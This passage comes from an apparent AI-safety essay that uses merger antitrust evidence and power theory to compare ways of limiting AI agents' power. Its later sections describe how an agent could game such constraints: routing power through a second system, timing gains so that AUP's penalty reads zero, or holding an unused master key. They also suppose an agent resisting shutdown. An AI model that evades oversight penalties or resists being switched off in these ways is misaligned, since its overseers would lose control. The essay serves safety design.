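The assumption about how customers switch between products can change whether a merger is judged harmful. *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025) simulates mergers that put books under common ownership. A plain model, in which readers switch in proportion to market share, predicted price rises of 3 and 3.7 percent for two mergers within a genre. A model that used customer reviews to measure how similar books were predicted rises of 5.6 and 8.9 percent. A regulator who relied on the plain model would have approved two mergers that look harmful under the review-based model and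 challenged one that looks harmless under it. The mergers never took place, so neither model's price predictions can be checked against real prices, but the review-based model predicts readers' choices better.

*A Daubert Discipline for Merger Simulation* (Werden, Froeb and Scheffman, 2004) proposed that an expert presenting a simulation in court should justify every modelling choice that is likely to matter, or show how much the result changes under a different choice. This would show a judge which assumptions the prediction depends on, though it would not correct a bad assumption.

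Simulations have sometimes predicted price increases well. Before a merger between painkiller makers in Sweden, economists predicted that the merging firms would raise prices by 34 percent. According to *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, they raised them by 42 percent, or 35 percent relative to a comparison group. The two firms were the only competitors in the largest segment of the market, so it was unusually clear where customers would go. Airline fares were harder to predict. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) reports that, in a test on the merger of American Airlines and US Airways, a more flexible model predicted the later fares much better than the standard simulation did.

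### The dispute over presumptions

Supporters of effects-based analysis object that a firm can be large because it is efficient, and that a rule against size will stop some mergers that would have helped customers. The think tanks that make this case mostly favour light regulation. The Institute for Policy Innovation's *A Better Way to Judge Mergers* warns that blocking efficient mergers would weaken American firms against foreign ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Turning Back the Clock* attacks the evidence behind structural presumptions, including a study of rising concentration that courts still relied on in the 1960s, although its flaws were known by 1950. The International Center for Law & Economics, or ICLE (2023), reviewed several prominent mergers and argued that the harms critics had predicted never occurred.

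ICLE's examples show that critics can be badly wrong, but a handful of famous mergers is too small a sample to tell us how often. The American Hospital Association has promoted a study in which researchers argue more broadly that concentration alone is an unreliable guide to a merger's effects, and that economic models that ignore market conditions also tend to mispredict them. If the researchers are right on both points, a regulator has little reason to prefer one method over the other.

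The regulators moved toward effects-based analysis in 2010. Their guidelines that year focused on diverted sales in markets where products differ and gave much less weight to the level of the HHI.

One argument against relying on effects is that assessing them takes time and money. American agencies have 30 days to review a merger before deciding whether to demand detailed documents and data, and litigation can then take years. The FTC challenged a hospital merger in Toledo, Ohio, in 2011, and an appeals court did not rule until 2014 (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023, *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement*). The merging firms also hold most of the evidence about their costs, profit margins and plans. Nocke and Whinston defend concentration thresholds for cases where an agency lacks reliable figures for margins, diversion ratios and likely savings, which can happen even at trial.

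The economist Kwoka (2026) adds that regulators are bad at repairing the damage from harmful mergers. He wants stronger presumptions against mergers that greatly increase concentration, closer scrutiny of companies that make many acquisitions in digital markets, and more money for the agencies. His argument depends on wrongly approved mergers being harder to correct than wrongly blocked ones. Firms can often propose a blocked merger again in another form, but it is difficult to separate two firms that have combined their staff and factories.

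### When the change in concentration is enough

Nocke and Whinston tested whether the HHI could serve as a proxy for predicted harm. For each merger, they calculated the cost saving that would leave consumers as well off as before. A regulator should worry about a merger if the typical merger saves less than that amount.

They began with the Cournot model, in which firms sell identical goods and choose how much to produce. If two equal firms merge, each with a share s of the market, the fraction by which they must cut their costs is

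$$\frac{s}{\varepsilon-s}$$

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The shares of the other firms do not appear in the formula. With an elasticity of 1.5, two firms with about 7 percent each must cut their costs by 5 percent, even though their merger raises the HHI by only 102 points. If they can save only 3 percent, the merger harms consumers once it raises the index by more than 38 points.

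In two other models, firms sell different products and compete on price. The required saving is smaller in these models, but it still depends on the merging firms' shares and not on how the rest of the market is divided. In one of them, two merging firms that each have a 10 percent share need to save a little over 3 percent when a 1 percent rise in a firm's price reduces its sales by 5 percent.

Nocke and Whinston then simulated mergers in the beer industry, using existing estimates of demand for the main brands of five brewers in 39 local American markets. Each market has ten possible pairs of brewers, which gave them 390 hypothetical mergers. They simulated each merger with two versions of the demand estimates and at different levels of cost saving.

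The change in the HHI predicted the required saving very well. In one version of the calculation, an extra 100 points of change raised the required saving by 3.15 percentage points, while an extra 1,000 points in the level raised it by only 0.35 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. More flexible calculations found some effect of the level, but it was often small and not consistently in one direction.

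Nocke and Whinston compared these results with the 2010 thresholds then in force. The table shows the share of simulated mergers that harmed consumers. The range covers both versions of the demand estimates.

| How the 2010 guidelines treated the merger | If mergers save 3% of costs | If mergers save 5% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Presumed safe because the HHI was below 1,500 | 63–68% | 24–37% |
| Presumed harmful | 98–100% | 84–95% |

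Mergers presumed harmful nearly always were at the lower saving, but most of those presumed safe were harmful too. A rule based only on the change in the HHI did almost as well for consumers as a perfect regulator would have. With savings of 3 percent, the best cut-off was between 113 and 181 points. The 1982 and 2010 rules left consumers better off overall only once savings reached 5 percent, so Nocke and Whinston concluded that the thresholds were probably too lax.

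Mergers in the safe zone are rarely investigated in depth. Of 1,359 in-depth FTC inquiries between 1996 and 2011, only 29 concerned a change in concentration of less than 100 points. The 100-point threshold in the 2023 guidelines is close to the range that Nocke and Whinston found, though the guidelines don't rely on the change alone.

The beer results cannot settle whether the level of concentration matters, because they come from simulations rather than prices after real mergers. The simulations assume that brewers set prices independently, but the economists who estimated demand found evidence that brewers began tacitly coordinating prices after the 2008 MillerCoors venture. Coordination is the main reason to care about the level of concentration, since a few firms can coordinate more easily than many. Nocke and Whinston acknowledge this possibility but know of no general result linking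 the level of concentration to harm from coordination.

Evidence from real mergers gives less support for ignoring the level of concentration. *Do retail mergers affect competition?* examines 14 grocery mergers and reports that prices rose by more than 2 percent after five of them, four of which were in highly concentrated markets. Prices fell by more than 2 percent after another five, only one of which was in a highly concentrated market. This is a reason to be cautious about ignoring the level, but it doesn't settle the question, because the sample is tiny and the highly concentrated markets may also have had larger changes in concentration.

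### Merger screens and hospital prices

Hospital mergers provide a more direct test, partly because courts once misjudged so many of them. Between 1993 and 2000, federal and state authorities challenged eight hospital mergers in court and lost every time. In one case, a lower court found that merging the only two hospitals in Poplar Bluff, Missouri, would harm competition, but an appeals court overruled it. Many patients from the area already travelled to hospitals 85 and 150 miles away, so the appeals judges inferred that others would too if prices rose, and counted those hospitals as competitors.

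Garmon (2015), in *The Accuracy of Hospital Merger Screening Methods*, compared the predictions of several screens with prices after 26 mergers. Prices rose significantly more than at comparable hospitals after nine of the mergers, and significantly less after two. He calculated the HHI in three ways and applied the 2010 thresholds to each:

- With large regional markets, the index flagged only three of the nine mergers that raised prices.
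- With small local markets, it flagged 24 of the 26 mergers, including both of those that lowered prices.
- With markets drawn around the places each hospital's patients came from, it flagged 19, again including both that lowered prices.

Garmon also tried a measure called willingness to pay, which measures how much patients value having a hospital in their insurer's network. In the United States, private insurers negotiate prices with hospitals, and an insurer can resist a high price if its customers have another good hospital nearby. Willingness to pay rises when close substitutes merge, because losing both hospitals at once is worse than losing one while the other remains available.

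Willingness to pay rose by more than 5 percent in five of the nine harmful mergers and in neither of the two that lowered prices. Prices rose by an average of 11.2 percent in mergers above this cut-off and 0.7 percent in those below it. Six mergers had very high concentration under every market definition. In three of them, willingness to pay rose by more than 10 percent and prices rose by 21 percent on average. In the other three, willingness to pay rose by less than 5 percent and prices fell by 13 percent. The concentration index could not separate the two groups because it did not measure whether patients treated the hospitals as substitutes.

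These results are promising but fragile. Garmon chose the 5 percent cut-off after seeing where prices jumped, so the cut-off would probably predict less well for new mergers. Much of the pattern also comes from one extreme merger, without which none of the measures had a statistically significant relationship with price changes. When he replaced the model of how patients choose hospitals with another respectable model, nine mergers showed an increase of more than 10 percent in willingness to pay, but prices did not rise significantly after six of them.

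Full merger simulation did poorly, probably because Garmon had only the limited data available early in an investigation. In the published version, which covers 28 mergers, Garmon found that willingness to pay and upward pricing pressure were the most useful screens, and that concentration measures did better with flexible market boundaries.

Simulation performed much better in a larger test with consumer goods. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and actual price changes for 101 mergers. The simulations usually predicted larger price rises than occurred, but they were better at identifying mergers with large price changes than structural presumptions or simpler approximations of a merger's effects.

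This is the strongest evidence here for detailed effects analysis. A model that predicts a 10 percent price rise when the actual rise is 5 percent can still rank mergers correctly, and that ranking is most of what a regulator needs to decide which ones to investigate. The results may differ from Garmon's because of the data, since shops record detailed prices and quantities for consumer goods, while hospital prices are negotiated privately. The overprediction may also partly reflect which mergers regulators had allowed, since they would have tried to block those with the clearest signs of harm.

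### What happened after approved mergers

In his 2015 book *Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, Kwoka combined the results of many studies of completed mergers. According to the Benton Institute's *John Kwoka Calls For Merger Review Makeover*, he concluded that mergers approved over the previous two decades had led to higher prices. He blamed lenient enforcement.

Two FTC economists, Vita and Osinski, disputed this in *John Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, criticizing how Kwoka had built his sample. Kwoka replied, and Vita repeated in a rejoinder, *Kwoka's Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies*, that the sample's size, construction and composition were flawed. Both critics worked for an agency whose record Kwoka was attacking, but other economists share part of their concern. Researchers tend to study mergers that attracted attention, and journals may prefer striking results,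 so an average of published studies can overstate the harm from ordinary mergers.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Stillerman (2023), in *Merger Effects and Antitrust Enforcement*, avoided this problem by starting with all deals worth more than $280 million between makers of goods sold in American shops and keeping those in which the firms had competed in the same place. The final version, published in 2026, covers 47 deals and 129 product markets between 2006 and 2017, according to the Kogod School of Business.

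The average effect on prices was small, between a fall of 0.6 percent and a rise of 1 percent depending on the method. But the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7.5 percentage points. Many mergers therefore raised or lowered prices by several percent, so the small average doesn't rule out many harmful mergers. Larger changes in the HHI and larger market shares were both associated with larger price rises. In their December 2023 draft, Bhattacharya and colleagues also found that within a single merger, prices tended to rise more in places with a higher HHI, which is further evidence against ignoring the HHI's level altogether.

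They also estimated that the agencies behaved as if they challenged mergers they expected to raise prices by more than about 4.8 to 6.3 percent. A stricter standard would have lowered prices and blocked few mergers that reduced them, but it would have given the agencies far more work. If this is right, the fear of blocking good mergers is a weak objection to moderately stricter enforcement, at least for groceries and similar goods. However, the estimates depend heavily on method. The 2023 draft put the average price rise at 1.5 percent and the agencies' threshold at 8 to 9 percent.

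Brand and colleagues studied 558 hospital mergers between 2009 and 2016 and found that prices at the merging hospitals rose about 5 percent relative to prices at other hospitals. The increases were larger when patients had treated the merging hospitals as close substitutes. They were also larger than average for mergers antitrust agencies had investigated in depth and then allowed, which suggests officials could recognize risky mergers but could not always stop them.

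The full effect on hospital prices took four or five years to appear, because hospitals renegotiate their contracts with insurers at different times, so a regulator who checked after one year would have seen only part of it. The average increase three years after a merger fell from about 9 percent for hospitals that merged in 2009 to 1 percent for those that merged in 2013. Stricter enforcement may have contributed, but Brand and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive.

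### Lessons for constraints on AI agents

A simple measure can predict harm well if it tracks the right quantity. The designer of the scheduling assistant could limit the number of rooms it reserves each week, but this would treat a room at seven in the morning, when nobody else wants one, the same as a room at ten. A limit that weighted each reservation by the number of colleagues who usually request that slot would be almost as easy to compute and would track the harm much more closely, even though the designer would still not know what any colleague was trying to achieve.

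A detailed model of effects can miss harm that this simple count would catch. For example, the assistant might predict that colleagues who lose the ten o'clock room will spread evenly across the free slots. If most of them can meet only in the morning, that prediction is far too optimistic, much like that of the plain model of book sales that ignored which books were similar. Adding more detail would not help unless it corrected that assumption. Following Werden and colleagues, the designer could run the prediction under several assumptions about how people respond, and require approval for any plan that looks harmful under at least one of them.

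Nocke and Whinston's result gives only limited support to Turner's final AUP formula, which also ignores the level of power. They studied rivals that compete independently and mergers that do harm by raising prices. An agent that is already very powerful may be able to do things nobody can reverse, and the merger models include nothing like this.

Even a well-chosen measure needs a baseline. In *A Sufficient Statistics Approach to Merger Evaluation*, Alfano, Carnehl and Stahl (2026) prove that in a broad family of models, a merger benefits consumers exactly when it raises the merging firms' combined revenue. This removes the need for a full simulation, but to apply the test to European mergers, they still have to estimate what the revenue would have been without the merger.

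Economists rarely observe what the most dangerous mergers would have done, because regulators block them or firms never propose them. Garmon tried to reduce this problem by including mergers from the years when the authorities kept losing in court. Designers of AI agents have an advantage here, because they can run an agent in a simulated office with the constraint switched off, record the loss the model predicts for each colleague, and compare it with what happens to them. The comparison is only as realistic as the simulated colleagues, but designers can repeat it thousands of times without harming real people.

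## When an agent's gain is and is not someone else's loss

If the total amount of power were fixed, it would hardly matter which of the two constraints a designer chose. Other people would lose whatever an agent gained, so limiting its gains would also limit their losses. Many writers have thought of power this way. Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, finds the idea in Thucydides and Machiavelli, and in Hobbes's remark that a man's power is only the excess of his power over someone else's. Modern scholars of international relations such as John Mearsheimer describe states as competing for shares of world power. Read believes that everyone's power can grow or shrink at once, but he admits that most arguments for this view are brief and that the longer ones have serious gaps.

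### Power in a constant-sum game

Turner's early posts suggested that capable agents with different goals would end up fighting over resources. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Turner proved a version of this for constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c. For example, chess is a constant-sum game with c = 0 if a win is worth 1 point, a loss is worth −1 and draws count as wins for Black.

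They define a player's power as the most reward she could expect if she chose her best action while everyone else kept to their present strategies, averaged over the goals she might have:

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

Here σ is the list of everyone's strategies, σ₋ᵢ is the same list without player i, tᵢ is the player's type (which fixes her goal), and f is the reward she expects from action aᵢ. The theorem is that in a constant-sum game

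$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma)\ \ge\ c$$

and that the two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing her strategy alone.

A player's best action earns at least as much as what she is doing now, so her power is at least her present expected reward. Adding this up over all the players gives the inequality, because their present rewards add up to c. The two sides are equal only if nobody has a better action.

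A coin game shows where the extra power comes from. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a point if the coins match and the second wins it if they differ, so c is 1. Suppose the first player chooses heads 70 percent of the time and the second chooses each side half the time. The first player wins half the time whatever she does, so her power is 0.5. The second could win 70 percent of the time by always choosing tails, so his power is 0.7. The total is 1.2, and the extra 0.2 is the difference between the 0.7 he could win and the 0.5 he wins now. If the first player learns to choose each side half the time, the second player's power falls to 0.5 and the total to 1.

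Her own power stays at 0.5 throughout, because it depends only on what he does. By this measure, a player who makes fewer mistakes can reduce someone else's power without gaining any. A limit on her own power would not detect the change. In principle AUP would also miss it, because an agent's attainable utility stays the same when it learns to act optimally.

Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. In a chess game between two beginners, both have the power to win, because either one would win easily by switching to perfect play. If both players are already perfect, only one has that power.

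The result weakens when goals overlap because the last step of the proof assumes that the players' total reward is constant. Without that assumption, the proof shows only that the players' powers add up to at least their current total reward, with equality at an equilibrium. That total can be larger at one equilibrium than at another. In a version of the coin game where both players win a point whenever the coins match, choosing at random is an equilibrium because each player wins half the time and neither can improve alone. Each then has a power of 0.5. Always showing heads is also an equilibrium, but each player has a power of 1, so both gain power by moving from the first equilibrium to the second.

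Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical rewards, their powers add up to the most that each could have. This is true when both show heads but false when both choose at random, so it can hold only for players who have coordinated. He left games between identical rewards and pure conflict to later research, and most workplaces fall in that range. The scheduling assistant's user and her colleagues compete for the room at ten o'clock, but they all want the company to survive. A designer can't use the theorem to work out how much of an agent's gain there comes at other people's expense. For games of pure conflict, the assumption that rewards have a fixed total already contains much of the conclusion.

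### Ten machines

An example without strategy shows how the measures differ. Suppose an agent controls 2 of 10 identical machines, and two people, Ruth and Paul, control 4 each. Let each party's power be the base-2 logarithm of the number of machines it controls. Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power gives the same number if each machine lets its holder attain exactly one goal for certain. The agent has 1 bit of power, and Ruth and Paul have 2 bits each. The HHI is 20² + 40² + 40², or 3,600.

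The agent could build 4 more machines, disable 2 of Ruth's, or take those 2 for itself.

| | Agent's power | Ruth's power | Paul's power | Agent's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits | 20% | 3,600 |
| Agent builds 4 more | 2.58 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 43% | about 3,469 |
| Agent disables 2 of Ruth's | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 25% | 3,750 |
| Agent takes 2 of Ruth's | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 40% | 3,600 |

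When the agent triples its holding by building new machines, the HHI falls. The agent was the smallest holder, so its growth brings the three shares closer together. The index returns to its starting level of 3,600 only when the agent has 7 machines out of 15. A designer who capped the index at that level would therefore let the agent grow from 2 machines to 7.

When the agent takes Ruth's machines, the index doesn't change. The agent and Ruth swap shares, so the shares are still 20, 40 and 40 percent, and the index adds up their squares regardless of who holds which. This is reasonable in merger law, where the main concern is how much competition customers can rely on, and which seller is the largest matters less. But a constraint on an agent needs to take into account who holds the machines.

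The index rises by 150 points when the agent disables two machines, more than the 100-point increase that American agencies worry about in a concentrated market. Yet the agent is no more powerful than before. Its share rises from 20 to 25 percent only because fewer machines are left, and Paul's share rises for the same reason, although he has done nothing.

Both constraints would penalize taking, but only the own-power limit would penalize building, and only the effects constraint would penalize disabling. When the agent takes machines from Ruth, it gains 1 bit and she loses 1 bit, but these amounts are equal only because of the numbers in this example. If the agent took just one machine, they would have 3 each, or 1.58 bits, so the agent would gain 0.58 bits and Ruth would lose only 0.42. Taking doesn't change the total number of machines, but it can change the total number of bits, because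 an extra machine adds more bits for someone who has fewer. If a designer limited the total loss of power and included the agent in the total, the agent could take machines from anyone who had more than it did.

Building machines can also harm others in ways that counting the machines doesn't reveal. Suppose the building's electricity supply can run only 10 machines at a time and divides the time equally among all 14. Ruth's four machines now do the work of about 2.9, so she and Paul lose about half a bit each, while the agent gains 1.1 bits. The shares and the HHI are the same as if electricity were plentiful. If electricity were plentiful, the agent might instead lend Ruth and Paul two of its new machines each, which would raise them both to 2.58 bits. Read criticizes the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who made the fullest case that power can grow for everyone, for considering only the power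 of society as a whole and ignoring what individuals get. A designer who looked only at total power would make the same mistake.

Read also cites the political theorist Keith Dowding's warning against a "blame fallacy", the assumption that if someone is powerless, someone else must be powerful enough to stop her. If two of Ruth's machines wear out, she has 1 bit left, just as she would if the agent had disabled them. An effects constraint needs a baseline to tell these cases apart.

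### A key the agent never uses

Now suppose the agent obtains a master key that can run or lock any of the 10 machines, but never uses it. The shares stay the same, and neither Ruth nor Paul loses anything. Under an effects constraint based on predicted outcomes, getting the key counts as almost harmless. Even if there were a 1 percent chance that the agent would lock all but one of Ruth's machines, her expected loss would be only 0.02 bits.

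If power includes what the agent could do, its own power has grown a great deal, from 1 bit to 3.32, because it could now control all 10 machines. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines power this way, as the range of outcomes an agent could bring about, including how likely it could make each one. With the key, the agent can do everything it could do before and more, so its range has widened even though its behaviour hasn't changed. The key would also count under AUP, provided that the agent's goal would benefit from more machines. If the goal needs only two, the key adds nothing to the agent's attainable utility.

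The earlier cases already depended on this kind of capacity. The agent could disable Ruth's machines only because it had some way to reach them, so her 2 bits were never secure, though the starting figures didn't show this.

Political philosophers have a name for her position. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) defends freedom as non-domination, a view he traces back to the Roman republic. On this view, a person is free in a choice only if nobody has the power to interfere in it at will. Pettit contrasts this with Isaiah Berlin's idea that a choice is free if all the doors are open. He imagines a doorkeeper who could shut any of the doors but leaves them alone. A person can then walk through any door, but only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power standby control.

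Pettit gives a more ordinary example in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), of an employer who could fire a worker for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes. She has plenty of latitude but still depends on the employer's goodwill. Pettit's idea of interference includes blocking an option, making it more burdensome, misleading someone about it, and credibly threatening to do any of these things. The agent could use its key to lock one of Ruth's machines, slow it down, or falsely report that it was broken. Only the lock would change a count of the machines she controls.

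Pettit thinks freedom as non-domination requires people to have adequate and equal security in their basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in their society. Their security is adequate if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This doesn't require complete protection from everybody, which would be impossible. Laws and social norms can both provide some of this security. A powerful person may hold back to avoid being shunned, but an AI agent may not care about that, so Ruth would probably have to rely more on technical and legal checks.

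Pettit is replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper wrong is subordination, meaning a relation of inferiority to another person. As Pettit reads Kolodny, a stronger party may be able to end the subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power, and only natural persons can subordinate anyone. On this reading, an agent with a key could never subordinate Ruth, though its owner could. Pettit thinks it doesn't help if the agent leaves the key unused, because Ruth still depends on the agent's restraint.

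Pettit also requires that a dominating party know about its power, because without that knowledge it cannot interfere. This condition suits people better than machines. By this standard, an agent that has copied the key into a folder of old files without recognizing it does not yet dominate anyone. A designer should count the key anyway, since the agent could find out what it is for.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's earlier work to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Sparrow argues that even if such a system cared about people, they would be like the pets of a kind owner, who do well only as long as the owner wishes. He thinks this would be true even of a system guaranteed never to want to harm them, because it still could if it wanted to. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) replies that the same argument would show that nobody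 should want God to exist, since God could also interfere in anyone's life and nobody could prevent it. People who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises.

Luck's reply is a good objection to the claim that domination is always a disaster, but it is much less useful to a designer. Philosophers can define God as perfectly good, but a designer has to infer an agent's motives from its behaviour and may get them wrong. A designer who is unsure of the motives of the agent with the master key has reason to worry about the key, whether or not domination is bad in itself.

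Sparrow also says what would make power compatible with freedom, which is that the people subject to it can challenge it and, in the end, remove it. If the key opened Ruth's machines only when she approved, the agent could not interfere at will. Building machines gives the agent no hold over Ruth or Paul, at least while electricity is plentiful. A constraint based on non-domination would therefore give different answers from both of the others:

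| What the agent does | Breaches an own-power limit? | Breaches an effects constraint? | Dominates someone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds 4 machines | Yes | No | No |
| Disables 2 of Ruth's | No | Yes | Yes |
| Takes 2 of Ruth's | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gets a master key and never uses it | Yes | No | Yes |

The protein agent with its hundreds of unused credentials is in the same position as the agent with the key. Non-domination explains why the people who run the systems those credentials open might object to the agent having them, even though they have no complaint about the computing power it has rented.

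### One hostile step

A constraint based on non-domination must quantify what one party could do to another. *A mathematical theory of power* (2024) calculates how much one player's reward depends on the other's attitude towards him. In its simplest example, God can give Man 100 points or take 100 away, and chooses according to whether he wishes Man well or ill. God's potential power over Man is 200, the most possible in this game, and Man has none over God because he has no choice to make. This measure counts the power to help as well as the power to harm.

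Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, count only harm. They define the power that player j has over player i as the difference j could make to i's reward by turning hostile for a single step:

$$\text{power}(i,j)=\Big(r+\mathbb{E}\left[U_i(s')\right]\Big)-\min_{a_j}\Big(r_{a_j}+\mathbb{E}\left[U_i(s'_{a_j})\right]\Big)$$

The first bracket is the reward that i expects, now and later, if j acts as usual. The second is what i would expect if j took the action that hurts i most and then went back to acting as usual. If i loses 10 points whatever j does, j has no power over i, because j's choice makes no difference.

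Each player then maximizes its task reward minus λ times the power that the others have over it. Li and Dennis illustrate this with an attack-defense game. A player who chooses X earns 3 points if the other player cooperates and nothing if the other attacks. A player who chooses Y earns 2 points either way. Choosing X gives the other player 3 points of power, so X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2. The player switches to Y once λ is above one-third.

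Li and Dennis also prove that the adjusted game is equivalent to an ordinary game in which, with probability λ, an adversary takes control of another player for one randomly chosen step. At λ = ⅓, a player who chooses X earns 3 points two-thirds of the time, or 2 on average, the same as from Y. They use this equivalence to show that the adjusted game always has an equilibrium. Nash's theorem guarantees one for ordinary finite games, but it doesn't directly cover games whose rewards depend on the players' strategies.

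A larger version of the game has five cooperative options, which earn between 3 points and 1 point. The riskiest exposes a player to a loss of 5 points in an attack, and the safest to none. The best option becomes safer as λ rises past 0.2, 0.4, 0.67 and 1. Each change lowers the reward by half a point, but the first removes 2.5 points of the other player's power and the last only half a point, so a little caution is a much better trade-off than complete safety.

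Li and Dennis then trained pairs of simulated cooks to make soup. One cook could reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. The cooks shared a nearby pot, and each also had a private pot further away. They could make nine soups if one used the shared pot, but the other could ruin a soup there with a single wrong ingredient. If both used their private pots, they made eight soups and neither could spoil the other's work. In a second version, the ingredients were chemicals, and mixing them caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points.

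| Version and training | Task reward | Power over each cook |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Soup, with power penalty (λ = 0.25) | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| Chemicals, task reward only | 104.7 | about 140,000 and 242,000 |
| Chemicals, with power penalty (λ = 0.0001) | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

In both versions, the penalty lowered the task reward by about 10 percent. It reduced the cooks' power over each other by about 60 percent in the soup version and by more than 99.9 percent in the version with chemicals. These figures are averages over five training runs. Results without the penalty varied enormously from run to run in the version with chemicals.

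Li and Dennis also tried a training method that replaced one cook's moves with hostile ones at random, with probability λ. This worked fairly well for soup. With chemicals, hostile moves were so rare that the cooks seldom learned from them, and one cook remained exposed to a loss of nearly 300,000 points. The penalty in the table avoids this problem by calculating the worst hostile move at every step, but it needs a simulator that can go back and try a different move, which a real office doesn't have.

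Another finding is that players must keep guarding against each other after something goes wrong. If the penalty applied only at the start of the game, the others would trust a cook more after he misbehaved once, because the calculation allows for just one hostile step, and they would go back to depending on him. A designer who checked an agent's power over Ruth only on the day of deployment would run a similar risk.

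These experiments are good evidence that a team can limit mutual dependence with only a modest loss in performance, but weaker evidence about bystanders. The cooks wanted the same soups, and each protected itself by moving to its own pot. Ruth may have no other machines to move to. To protect her, the designer would have to reverse the measure and penalize the agent for the power it has over her, which Li and Dennis didn't test.

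The measure would at least count the unused key. If one command can lock all but one of Ruth's machines, the agent has 2 bits of power over her from the moment it gets the key, because it could reduce her from 2 bits to 0 in a single step. But if each command locks only one machine, the agent's power over her is 0.42 bits, even though it could lock three machines in three steps. Li and Dennis leave multi-step attacks to future work. Until someone extends the measure, the result will depend heavily on what the designer counts as a step.

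### What the agent would have a share of

A designer who still wanted something like a market-share test would have to say what the agent has a share of. Read draws on the political scientist David Baldwin, who argued that a statement about power means little unless it specifies who has power over whom, to do what, in what situation and by what means. Military strength may decide a war but be useless in a trade dispute. Similarly, an agent with 43 percent of the machines may have no influence over whom the company hires.

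There is therefore no single market for AI power, and the designer would have to define a narrow one. The designer could adapt the merger authorities' test by asking what Ruth would use if she lost her machines. Suppose a cloud company will rent her up to 90 identical machines immediately at no extra cost. Losing two of her own reduces her options from 94 machines to 92, a loss of 0.03 bits. If the rental takes a day to arrange and she has a deadline this afternoon, the relevant market is the original 10 machines, and losing the same two is a loss of one bit.

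Even within a well-defined market, holdings need a common unit to be added up. Machines are easy to count, but an agent may also have money, passwords and the trust of senior managers. Bits can describe all of these as options, but a person with one machine has 0 bits, so her share of the power would be zero even though she can still do some work.

It is also unclear when several agents should count as one holder. Merger law adds together the market shares of firms that have the same owner. Suppose five copies of one AI model each control 2 of the 10 machines. The HHI is 2,000 if the copies are separate holders and 10,000 if they are one. Ownership is a poor guide because copies that belong to different companies may respond to the same situation in the same way.

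None of these problems arises if the aim is only to protect Ruth. The designer can compare what she can do now with what she could do after a hostile move by the agent, without knowing anyone's share of anything. Shares become useful when the concern is a future conflict. Read accepts that some contests are zero-sum, above all wars, where what matters is strength relative to the enemy. Some theorists conclude that even in peacetime a state's power depends on how likely it is to win a future war. Read thinks nobody should accept or dismiss this argument too quickly.

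Trying to shut down an agent that resists would be a contest of this kind. When the agent builds four machines, Ruth and Paul lose nothing they can use today. But the agent started with a quarter as many machines as the two of them together, and it now has three-quarters as many. If winning a conflict depended on machines, they would now be less likely to win, and they might not find out until they tried to switch the agent off.

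## How each kind of constraint can be gamed

A limit on the agent's own power would count the four machines, which would give the designer some warning. But if a second agent built and ran them for the same purpose, the limit would not count them, and Ruth and Paul would be just as likely to lose. Every measure of power leaves something out, and an agent that searches widely for high-scoring plans will tend to find plans that exploit the omission, whether or not it wishes to cheat. A designer can often predict what those plans will be by reading the formula.

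### Power held somewhere else

AUP's final penalty compares forecasts of how well the agent could pursue its goal after acting and after pausing for one step. In the order-processing example, renting servers raised the agent's prospects from 10 to 15. Once the servers are running, its prospects are 15 whether it acts or pauses, so the penalty returns to zero. The formula can therefore penalize a gain in power only while the gain is happening.

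Stuart Armstrong, who helped develop the idea of low-impact AI, argued that an agent could get past that moment without being penalized. Turner published the objection and his reply on his website, TurnTrout. Attainable utility is the best an agent could do, so an agent can change the quantity the penalty measures by restricting its own future actions. It might give power to a second system and accept limits on itself, so that its own measured ability stays the same. Armstrong considered the second system only an especially clear example of the problem.

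Turner replied that the later versions of AUP measure the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, which includes anything another system achieves for it. If restrictions hold that figure at 10, the agent has gained nothing and has no reason to make the effort. This is a good answer for restrictions that last, but Armstrong was worried about timing. If a pause would only delay a plan, and acting now would set the agent back by the same amount, both forecasts might be 14. The penalty would then be zero, even though the agent started at 10.

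Turner answered "I basically agree" to the general form of the objection and wondered whether some other design would remove the incentive. He didn't accept that the problem was fatal, because critics had said the same of earlier problems that turned out to be faults in one design choice, and he expected the same to be true of this one. That precedent is weak support, because the objection applies to what all the versions do, which is measure the agent's best possible performance and compare it with a nearby alternative.

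One of Turner's repairs probably made matters worse. A penalty that counts losses of ability penalizes an agent for restricting itself, at least when no gain elsewhere offsets the loss. When Turner stopped counting losses, the agent could restrict itself without penalty. An AUP agent also has a reason to commit itself to permanent inaction as early as possible, a related fault that Turner listed among the main remaining problems.

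### Four ways to shrink a measured loss

An effects constraint can register harm that an agent does through another system, provided the forecast follows the consequences that far. Its weaknesses are in how it calculates a loss. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* gives a general formula that covers both relative reachability and AUP, and the same formula fits a penalty for other people's losses:

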